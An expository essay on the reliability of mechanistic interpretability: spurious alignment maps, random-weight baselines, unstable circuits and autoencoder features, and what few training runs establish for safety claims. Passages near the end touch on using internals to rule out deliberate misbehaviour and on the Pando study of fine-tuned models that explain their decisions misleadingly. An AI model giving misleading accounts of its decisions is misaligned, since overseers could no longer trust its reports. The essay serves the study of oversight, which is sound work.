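Network B adds ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁). Suppose we give it a third unit that sums the inputs but has an outgoing weight of zero. It would be false to claim that this network computes OR and AND, then outputs 1 if OR is 1 and AND is 0, but the following alignment map makes that claim pass.

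| OR | AND | Activations that stand for this combination | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1, 0, 1 or 0, 1, 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0, 0, 2 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0, 0, 3 | 0 |

The first three rows contain the network's activations on the four XOR cases. No input produces the last combination, but an interchange intervention does, by copying the value of OR from a run on (0, 0) into a run on (1, 1). We can choose which activations represent this combination, so we choose some that make the network output 0, as the algorithm requires. The network's output then matches the algorithm's under every interchange intervention.

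The map performs the computation that the network was supposed to perform. To copy the value of AND from a run on (1, 1) into a run on (1, 0), we replace the activations 1, 0, 1 with 0, 0, 2. The output falls from 1 to 0 because the map sets unit 1 to 0. But only the idle unit distinguishes (1, 1) from (0, 0), so without it there would be no value of AND to copy.

Two conditions make this possible. The layer must have different activations for inputs that the algorithm treats differently, and enough unused activations must lead to each output. The original network B fails the first condition because both of its units are silent on (0, 0) and on (1, 1). A layer with thousands of continuously varying activations will usually meet both conditions.

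Allowing only linear maps makes such fits rarer, but it doesn't always prevent them. Writing $h_1$, $h_2$ and $h_3$ for the three activations, we can rotate the coordinates so that two of the new ones are

$$o = \tfrac{1}{2}(h_1 + h_2) + \tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}h_3, \qquad n = \tfrac{1}{2}(h_1 + h_2) - \tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}h_3.$$

The output is always $o + n$. The value of $o$ is 0 for inputs (0, 0), 1.21 when exactly one input is 1, and 1.41 for (1, 1). The corresponding values of $n$ are 0, −0.21 and −1.41. If we treat $o$ as OR, $n$ as AND and any output above ½ as 1, every interchange intervention again matches the algorithm. For example, combining $o$ from (1, 1) with $n$ from (0, 0) gives 1.41, which counts as 1. Ablating the idle unit would expose the mistake, because the network would behave the same but the map could no longer recover AND.

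If researchers may use any map, "computes OR and AND" fits almost any network that computes XOR, so it explains no more than "computes XOR" does. A schema meant to hold across training runs therefore needs a stated limit on which maps are allowed.

### Dead salmon and random weights

A simple way to check whether a test can fail is to run it on a network that has learned nothing. Neuroscientists did something similar in 2009, when they put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Standard methods of the time found places in its brain whose signals seemed to predict the emotional situations, because the analyses tested many places without correcting for the number of tests.

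In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, an overlapping team (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) did something similar with BERT, a language model, after setting its weights at random. They ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it and averaged the activations over each sentence. Several of the main directions of variation in these averages correlated significantly with whether the review was positive. A simple classifier, or probe, could also predict this from the activations better than the team would expect from a network that had learned nothing.

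Some findings of this kind are due to chance. Anyone who tests 100 unrelated directions at the usual 5 per cent threshold should expect about five false positives. A probe can also succeed on a network with random weights, because the network still turns different words into different activations. The probe can learn that the activations for "awful" go with bad reviews, even though the network does not use the difference.

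Méloux and colleagues review similar results for many other methods. Researchers have found seemingly interpretable features in random transformers using sparse autoencoders, and the exhaustive searches for circuits also yielded several explanations of random networks. Méloux and colleagues suggest repeating an analysis on the same architecture with random weights and counting only the results that clearly exceed this baseline, a check they call a very low bar. When they tried it with probes, it eliminated some false findings and made others much weaker.

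McCann ran a check of this sort when he tested his autoencoder on structured noise. A claim about a shared mechanism also needs a harder comparison. A random network doesn't do the task, so if a schema fits a trained network better than a random one, that may show only that training taught the network something. Trained networks that do the task in a known, different way are a better test of whether the schema is specific.

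### Running the search again

Interpretability methods can give different results on a single network, so finding different features or circuits in two training runs doesn't necessarily mean that the runs differ. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard treated circuit discovery as statistical estimation, in which a circuit, like the result of an opinion poll, would vary if someone sampled again. They studied EAP-IG, a popular method that uses gradients to estimate how much each connection matters. *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) reports that the circuits changed markedly when paraphrased prompts defined the same behaviour.

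Sparse autoencoders must themselves be trained, and the features they learn depend partly on the random seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), Paulo and Belrose trained autoencoders on the same activations from one language model and changed only the autoencoder's seed. In autoencoders with about 131,000 features, trained on one part of Llama 3 8B, only about 30 per cent of the features recurred across seeds. Paulo and Belrose recommend treating the features as a useful way to divide up the activations, rather than as a complete list of what the model uses.

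This result gives a baseline for comparing models. If two autoencoders for one model share 30 per cent of their features, then a 30 per cent overlap between autoencoders for two training runs is no evidence that the runs differ.

### Different inputs, different circuits

Bayat Makou and colleagues measured how much a circuit depends on the inputs used to find it. In their main task, copying, a prompt contained five words, a target word, ten distracting words and then the first five words again, and the model had to produce the target. They grouped words into four bands by how often they occur in the training data. Four sets of prompts each used words from a different band, and a fifth set mixed the bands in proportion to frequency.

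They used ACDC, an algorithm that tests a model's connections one at a time. It replaces the value a connection carries with the value from a corrupted prompt, and removes the connection if the output hardly changes. They ran it three times, with fresh prompts, for each of the five sets in each of five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits.

In the next table, overlap is again the fraction of connections that both circuits share. For connections found for only one set of prompts, the last column compares how much they improved accuracy on the other sets with how much they improved it on that set.

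| Model | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Benefit on other sets, relative to own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 0.795 | 0.763 | 81% |
| Pythia-160m | 0.589 | 0.557 | 93% |
| Pythia-410m | 0.446 | 0.430 | 96% |
| Pythia-1b | 0.478 | 0.465 | 94% |
| Pythia-1.4b | 0.385 | 0.366 | 97% |

In the largest model, a circuit for rare words and one for common words differ in most of their connections, but two circuits for rare words differ almost as much. Connections found only with rare words also help nearly as much with common ones. Comparing just one circuit of each kind could therefore wrongly suggest that the model has separate mechanisms for rare and common words, which Bayat Makou and colleagues call "phantom specialization".

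Interventions supported the same conclusion. In the four larger models, the team copied the activations at the final position from one prompt into another. The output followed the source prompt at least 94 per cent of the time, almost regardless of whether the two prompts came from the same band. The tests could have given the opposite result, as they did in the small networks trained to follow two different rules, where connections specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other.

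A common way of scoring circuits can hide how incomplete they are. Many studies keep every outgoing connection of any component in a circuit, even those the algorithm removed. The team scored the connections found in all five sets of prompts both ways. Accuracy was 0.51 to 0.99 when they kept all of the components' outgoing connections, but only 0.12 to 0.62 when they kept just the listed connections.

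The evidence comes from one model family and mostly from one simple task, although a smaller study of subject–verb agreement gave similar results. ACDC also keeps or removes each connection for the whole prompt, so the comparison could miss cases where two bands use the same connection at different positions.

Two circuits extracted from the same Pythia-1.4b model using the same kind of words overlap by only 0.385. This is roughly the most overlap researchers should expect between circuits from two training runs, even if the runs ended with identical weights.

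### How much uniqueness a schema needs

Bayat Makou and colleagues suggest that circuit-discovery methods sample from a class of circuits that do the same job. A mechanism schema can accommodate such a class. If several placements of one algorithm pass every test, they share a schema, and only the fillers are in doubt. The XOR network raises a more serious problem because different algorithms also passed. Those are rival schemas, and calling them equivalent would hide the differences between them.

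A more pragmatic reply is that an explanation need only support prediction and control. In their study of small networks, Méloux and colleagues point out that classical mechanics has two formulations, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, which posit different underlying entities but make the same predictions. The choice between two equally accurate explanations may not matter to someone who wants to control one particular network. It matters more for a claim about multiple training runs, because explanations that make the same predictions for every experiment on one network can still make different predictions about a network from another run.

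The paper on dead salmon makes the pragmatic view more precise. Researchers first specify the questions an explanation has to answer, the kinds of explanation they will allow and a measure of error. An explanation $e$ then has the average error

$$L(e) = \mathbb{E}_{q}\big[D\big(q(C),\, S_e(q)\big)\big],$$

where $q(C)$ is the network's true answer to question $q$, $S_e(q)$ is the answer that the explanation gives, and $D$ is the size of the difference. The problem is identifiable if only one of the allowed explanations has the lowest error, apart from symmetries that the researchers have agreed to ignore.

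Suppose we want to explain network A and allow only two explanations, the formula for A and the formula for B. If the questions are what A outputs on the four XOR cases, both formulas have an average error of 0. If we add A's output at (½, ½) and weight all five questions equally, the formula for A still has an average error of 0 but the formula for B has an average error of 0.2, so the explanation becomes identifiable.

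Identifiability therefore depends on the researcher's choices as well as on the network. A researcher could rule out so many kinds of explanation that only one is left, and the true one might be among those excluded. For example, a researcher who allows only logic gates can never find that unit 1 of network A is an adder.

Adding stricter criteria has a similar risk, but some are easy to justify. Méloux and colleagues recommend that an explanation account for the whole network and give causal reasons for whatever it leaves out. Requiring every part an explanation relies on to affect the output seems just as reasonable, and would have ruled out the idle unit. Preferring the simplest explanation is less helpful, because it did not single one out in the XOR experiments. It is also not obvious why an explanation should be preferred for having one node fewer.

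### Making discovery stable

Anani and colleagues try to remove the instability from circuit discovery itself. Their method can be added to any discovery algorithm that starts from a set of example inputs:

1. Delete each example at random with probability $p$, and run the algorithm on those that remain.
2. Repeat this many times (1,000 in the experiments) and count how often the algorithm selects each component.
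3. Keep a component if the algorithm selects it in clearly more than a share $\tau$ of the runs, and exclude it if the algorithm omits it that often. Otherwise make no decision, and leave it out of the final circuit.

They prove that, with 99.9 per cent confidence, the decisions to keep or exclude components will not change if someone adds, removes or replaces up to

$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5 - \tau)}{\log p} \right\rfloor$$

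examples. For image classifiers they used $p = 0.6$ and $\tau = 0.95$, which gives 1.17 before rounding down, so the guarantee covers a single change to a set of 50 images. One experiment on GPT-2 used $p = 0.99$, and the guarantee covered 59 changes to a set of 100 prompts. But deleting 99 per cent of the prompts leaves an average of only one in each run.

Certified circuits were generally smaller than ordinary ones. On three language tasks, they matched the perfect accuracy of EAP-IG's circuits with 38 to 75 per cent fewer connections. In ResNet-101, an image classifier, they kept about a third of the components, compared with 70 per cent for the ordinary circuits, and accuracy rose from 83 to 95 per cent. When Anani and colleagues rediscovered both kinds of circuit from unusual images of the same objects, the certified ones generally changed less than the ordinary ones.

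The accuracy figures for images need care, because the whole network scored only 78 per cent. On a set of photographs chosen to fool such classifiers, the network scored 7 per cent and the certified circuits 94 per cent. Anani and colleagues tested the circuit for each class only on images of that class, so a circuit that answered "crocodile" to every picture would get a perfect score for crocodiles. A circuit that correctly classifies images its network gets wrong may be a good detector, but it does not reproduce the behaviour it is supposed to explain.

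Anani and colleagues also report that certified circuits converge across random seeds. The seeds are for the discovery procedure, which is run on the same trained network each time. High agreement shows that the search is repeatable, but not whether another training run would contain the same circuit.

A stable explanation is also not necessarily unique. If a network has two equally good routes to an answer, an algorithm that always picks the same one will return a stable circuit and never reveal the other. An algorithm that picks between them at random may leave out both. In the version of network A with two copies of unit 1, suppose that each run of the algorithm selects just one copy, and that each copy appears in about half the runs. Neither copy would reach the threshold, so the certified circuit would have no adder, although the network cannot compute XOR without one. Researchers could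 avoid this by counting votes for roles instead of components, but they would first have to establish that the two copies fill the same role.

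## What a schematic explanation supports about a particular model

A circuit that researchers can find reliably may support a claim about a kind of network, such as that transformers trained in a certain way contain previous-token heads and induction heads. It may instead support a claim about a single network, such as that a particular deployed model uses those heads when it copies a customer's account number from a prompt, and that nothing else determines the digits it writes.

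Other training runs are direct evidence only for the claim about the kind of model. That claim can have exceptions and still be useful, for example if 49 runs in 50 have the heads. But if the deployed model is the one without them, a safety argument based on those heads fails.

Safety arguments usually depend on a claim about one network, often about what it lacks. Sharkey and colleagues suggest that mechanistic interpretability could one day support the claim that a model has no mechanism that would make it deliberately behave badly. In a weaker version, sometimes called enumerative safety, researchers would list all of a network's components, find none related to bioweapons, and predict that the model probably can't explain how to make them. A mechanism schema can't support either argument by itself because it deliberately leaves parts out, and even a correct schema for copying is compatible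 with almost anything in those parts.

### How little a few training runs establish

Suppose that a share $q$ of all training runs of some recipe end without mechanism M. If the runs are independent, the chance that $n$ of them all show M is $(1-q)^n$. If half of all runs lacked M, for example, nine runs would all show it only once in 512 attempts. The 95 per cent upper bound on $q$ is the value at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

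$$(1-q)^n = 0.05, \qquad\text{so}\qquad q = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

For nine runs, $0.05^{1/9}$ is 0.717, so the bound is 28 per cent.

| Runs, all of which show M | Upper bound on the share without M |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 9 | 28% |
| 50 | 6% |
| 299 | 1% |

Trott had nine seeds at each size of Pythia, and Bali and colleagues had 50 refits of their smaller designs but only five of GPT-2 small. Neither Trott nor Bali and colleagues reached a yes-or-no verdict on one mechanism, but their sample sizes indicate how many runs researchers can realistically study.

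The 28 per cent bound is the largest share of runs lacking M that is still reasonably plausible after nine successes, not the chance that the next run lacks M. If every value of $q$ had seemed equally likely beforehand, that chance would now be 1 in 11, or about 9 per cent.

The calculation also assumes that the test for M never passes a network that lacks it. If the test passes 30 per cent of such networks, a run fails with probability $0.7q$ instead of $q$, and the bound for nine runs rises from 28 to 40 per cent. False passes are a serious concern because many incompatible explanations can pass the usual tests.

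Researchers must also define M before they examine the runs. If they find that one of nine networks lacks a previous-token head and then loosen the schema until it fits all nine, the formula no longer applies, and they would need new runs to test the looser schema.

The most restrictive assumption is that the deployed model is another run of the same recipe. Deployed models are usually larger than the models in such studies, have different training data and have been through further training. For a model from another recipe, the formula gives no bound, however many seeds researchers have tested. Understanding why the mechanism forms can help here. For example, induction heads need information from an earlier layer, so researchers don't need to test 299 seeds to doubt that an ordinary one-layer transformer will form them.

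### Two rules that fit the same training data

In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Wattenberg and colleagues (2025) tested whether looking inside a network lets researchers predict how it will treat unfamiliar inputs. They trained small transformers to label strings of brackets as true or false, using data that fitted two rules equally well. Under the counting rule, a string is true if it has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. The nesting rule also requires each closing bracket to pair with an earlier opening one.

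We can check both rules by tracking depth, which is the number of opening brackets so far minus the number of closing ones. The counting rule requires the string to end at depth 0, and the nesting rule also requires the depth never to fall below 0.

| String | Depth after each bracket | Counting rule | Nesting rule | In the training data? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `(())` | 1, 2, 1, 0 | True | True | Yes |
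| `(()(` | 1, 2, 1, 2 | False | False | Yes |
| `())(` | 1, 0, −1, 0 | True | False | No |

After training, the team tested the models on 1,000 strings of the last type, where the rules disagree.

They trained 270 models, varying the number of layers (one to three), the number of heads per layer (two or four) and the strength of weight decay. Each combination had 15 models, from five sets of starting weights and three orders of the training data. Some of the 15 share starting weights or data order, so they are not 15 independent runs as defined in the calculation above.

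All the models labelled at least 99 per cent of familiar strings correctly, but their labels for new strings differed widely. Sixty-six followed the counting rule on every new string, and 61 of those had one layer. Another 28, all with two or three layers, gave the nesting rule's answer at least 90 per cent of the time. Depth and weight decay had the most influence on how models labelled the new strings, but changing only the starting weights or the data order could move a model's score on them by more than 90 percentage points. For some training settings, then, we can't predict which rule a particular model will follow from the settings and its accuracy on familiar strings.

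Twelve one-layer models followed neither rule on the new strings. They output "true" if the first bracket was an opening one and "false" otherwise. They cannot have relied on this shortcut for familiar strings, because it mislabels half of the false ones. Li and colleagues suggest that the shortcut is left over from early training and that the finished models suppress it only on familiar data. As evidence, many other one-layer models seemed to pass through the same stage, and the shortcut never persisted in models trained with weight decay. An explanation of everything a model does with familiar inputs can therefore omit the part that determines its output on new ones.

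### Attention patterns that predicted the rule

The team looked for signs of the nesting rule by examining how each head attends from the end of a string, where the model gives its answer. They called a head hierarchical if its attention separated positions with negative depth, where a string breaks the nesting rule, from other positions in at least 80 per cent of strings that had both kinds. Some hierarchical heads always attended more to positions with negative depth. Others, called sign-matching heads, attended to those positions only if the string ended at a negative depth, and otherwise attended to the other positions.

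The team looked for hierarchical heads using only familiar strings, and found that models with at least one were more likely to follow the nesting rule on new strings. One-layer models never had such heads and never learned the rule. Knowing whether a model had a hierarchical head helped predict its behaviour even when its depth and weight decay were already known. For every combination of depth and weight decay where behaviour varied widely, the median score of models without a hierarchical head was no higher than the lower quartile of models with one.

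This is good evidence that, across a population of models, internal structure can predict behaviour on unseen inputs. The team found the relationship in models whose answers to the new strings it could check. A developer with one large model has no such population to learn from, and finding a hierarchical head in that model only makes it more likely that the model follows the nesting rule.

Li and colleagues next made every head attend equally to all earlier tokens. Accuracy on familiar strings fell by only 0.5 per cent on average, while many models' answers to the new strings changed substantially. The two effects were only weakly correlated (0.24), but accuracy on familiar strings hardly changed, so there was little variation to correlate. The difference in the size of the effects is stronger evidence that ablation results on familiar strings carry over poorly to new ones.

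Surprisingly, flattening attention weakened the nesting rule in models whose heads attended to negative depths in the new strings, but strengthened it in models with sign-matching heads. Removing heads one at a time had smaller effects in the same directions. Sign-matching heads therefore predict the nesting rule even though they seem to interfere with it.

A quarter of the sign-matching heads that the team identified on familiar strings detected negative depth instead on the new ones. Li and colleagues suspect that backup circuits hide the effect of ablation on familiar data but become unreliable on unfamiliar data. They conclude that an ablation that has no effect on familiar inputs is only weak evidence against a proposed mechanism.

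### Useful traces and real mechanisms

Li and colleagues draw an instrumentalist conclusion from these results. Instrumentalists hold that science aims to predict what we can observe, whether or not the things its theories mention are real. On this view, researchers can use hierarchical heads to predict a model's answers without claiming to have found its mechanism. Li and colleagues compare their method to twin studies in genetics, which can be more informative than editing a gene because an edit may disrupt unrelated processes.

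A correlation across 270 models doesn't establish why one of them rejects a particular string. Similarly, a twin study can estimate how much genes contribute to a disease across a population, but it doesn't show what made one person ill.

Realists want explanations whose parts exist in the network and do what the explanation claims. Ayonrinde and Jaburi defend this aim by adapting the philosopher Hilary Putnam's "no miracles" argument, which holds that the success of science would be miraculous if its theories were not at least roughly true. They argue similarly that the features in a successful explanation of a neural network are real.

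The sign-matching heads are an awkward case for that argument because they predict successfully without doing the job that their name and pattern suggest. Their success can be explained without a miracle, since learning the nesting rule may produce these heads as a side effect, as Li and colleagues conjecture. A realist can plausibly reply that the prediction works because something real in the network tracks depth, and that further experiments should identify it. But the realist can then no longer infer that a pattern carries out the rule just because it predicts the rule.

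Méloux and colleagues add that realists can claim to have found the true algorithm only if their evidence singles it out. Pragmatists settle for useful predictions, but according to *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026), pragmatism can become an excuse for vagueness if researchers claim success on easy measures and avoid harder questions about generalisation.

A reliable trace is enough for choosing which models to test more thoroughly. But an engineer who relied on it to remove the nesting rule might delete the sign-matching heads and make the rule stronger.

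### Testing a claim about copying

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, propose principles for inferring claims about mechanisms from measurements. They number the principles from zero because the first, which concerns measurement, applies to all the others. We can apply these principles to the claim that a particular model completes "red fox and a red" with "fox" using a previous-token head and an induction head.

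| Principle | A check on the claim |
|---|---|
| 0. Every inference depends on how researchers measure. | Ablate the heads in more than one way, and see whether the same ones matter. |
| 1. The choice of parts is a hypothesis. | Compare single heads with groups of heads and with nearby MLP blocks. |
| 2. A network may represent information without using it. | Erase the record that "red" came before "fox". The induction head should lose its target. |
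| 3. Knowing that a part matters does not reveal its role. | Change what the induction head reads at the second position from "fox" to "cat". The score of "cat" should rise. |
| 4. Knowing each role does not reveal how the roles fit together. | Restore the induction head's normal attention after erasing the record. The model should answer "fox" again. |
| 5. Researchers should look for what stays the same, then reconsider their choice of parts. | Repeat the tests with longer prompts, other training runs and other model sizes. |

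The third principle guards against the common mistake of treating the effects of general disruption as evidence of what a component does. Ablating a head might lower the score of "fox" because the head copies that word, or because the sudden change disrupts later layers. Hu and colleagues describe a similar problem in zebra finches. Temporarily silencing one brain region disrupts the birds' song at once, but the song recovers after permanent damage to the same region. The immediate effect came partly from the disturbance to other regions. Substituting "cat" is a better test than ablation because general disruption is unlikely to favour that particular word.

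For the fourth principle, Hu and colleagues describe an experiment on mice that had to remember a planned movement during a delay. When researchers briefly silenced the relevant area in one hemisphere, its activity soon returned to the pattern for that movement. When they silenced the area in both hemispheres, the activity did not recover before the delay ended. Either hemisphere could preserve the plan and restore the other. The same design would show whether two induction heads share one role.

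The fifth principle can change the explanation itself. For example, if the tests show that a model uses the pointer route, the researcher has to switch to the coarser schema that covers both routes.

Hu and colleagues support their principles with examples from neuroscience and earlier work on networks, but do not test whether following them makes explanations more accurate. The principles also offer limited help in showing that nothing else drives the behaviour. The fifth comes closest, but it covers only the conditions someone has thought to try. A more direct test is to keep the proposed mechanism, ablate everything else and count the failures. If the full model copies correctly on 100 prompts and the isolated mechanism on only 90 of them, something else contributes to the other ten. Even a perfect score would not rule out a second mechanism that could produce the same behaviour, or one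 that acts only on other inputs.

### Using a schema on the next model

A schema is most useful for deciding where to start looking in a model. A researcher with the copying schema can run repeated random tokens through GPT-2 small, pick out the few of its 144 attention heads with the right attention patterns, and discard any pair in which the previous-token head isn't in an earlier layer than the induction head. The schema also suggests which interventions to try on the remaining heads and which results would count against it.

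Evidence from other runs also affects how much to trust a test on the next model. Suppose 95 per cent of runs produce a model with mechanism M, and a test passes 99 per cent of models with M but also 20 per cent of those without it. If the next model passes, the chance that it has M rises from 95 to about 99 per cent. If it fails, the chance drops to about 19 per cent, so in this example one failed test on the model itself outweighs the evidence from other runs.

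Several things need checking in each model, whatever the record elsewhere:

- which parts fill the roles
- whether interventions on those parts have the predicted effects
- how much of the behaviour the mechanism accounts for on the inputs that matter in deployment
- whether other parts take over after an ablation or on unusual inputs

Fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model, is a reason to repeat the checks. Sharkey and colleagues cite work suggesting that it mostly makes shallow changes to existing circuits, so a mechanism from the original model has a good chance of surviving. But fine-tuning can also hide a capability that a simple change to the model would restore, so finding the original mechanism in the fine-tuned model isn't enough to predict how that model will behave.

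*Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (2026) describes comparing a model's features or circuits before and after safety training to show that a structure said to make the model safer emerged during that training. This would be evidence about that particular model, but showing that the structure affects what the model does would still require an intervention.

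### What researchers say their methods can assure

Interpretability researchers are cautious about assurance. Barez and colleagues write that it is unclear whether current mechanistic methods are suitable and sufficient for the serious failures that behavioural tests handle badly. They warn that safety guarantees based on incomplete understanding may fail unexpectedly.

The strongest assurance about a model would be a mathematical proof that it will have some property on every input in a given range. Sharkey and colleagues judge that such proofs for large, general models are well beyond what mechanistic interpretability can currently support. Researchers have proved limits on the accuracy of a one-layer transformer on an artificial task, but only with great difficulty. For a model that takes actions, a proof would also have to cover its surroundings, which may be impossible to describe formally.

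*Pando* (2026) tests whether access to a model's internals helps with a more modest goal, predicting the model's decisions. It fine-tunes language models to make decisions according to a known decision tree. Some models explain their decisions truthfully, some misleadingly and some not at all. An investigator sees a model's answers to ten questions, sometimes with the output of an interpretability tool, and has to predict its further decisions.

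When the explanations were truthful, questioning the model worked at least as well as any tool that used its internals. Overall, internal access helped only when a tool isolated the features that mattered to the decision, and most tools did not. A schema might help by indicating which features to look for, but *Pando* compares tools and does not test this.

Outside auditors may not be able to run such tests at all. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* uses the term "audit gap" for the difference between the access a piece of evidence assumes and the access an independent checker can get. An auditor who receives only documents and the model's outputs can't ablate a head or patch an activation. A published schema for similar models would help the auditor ask the developer better questions but could not replace tests on the model.

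Méloux and colleagues recommend that researchers state which claim their evidence supports. A report should specify the behaviour and inputs, the remaining error, the uncertainty and any rival explanations that the evidence has not ruled out. If several explanations fit equally well, it should give all of them. These checks need not take much computation, even for large models. The comparison with randomised networks, for example, often needs no retraining, and 20 randomised versions are enough for a test at the usual 5 per cent level.

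Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that mechanistic explanations cover the network, while people usually deal with a larger system built around it. That system may include search tools, extra rounds of computation or several models. Even if a copying circuit works perfectly, a customer could receive someone else's account number because a search tool put the wrong one in the prompt.
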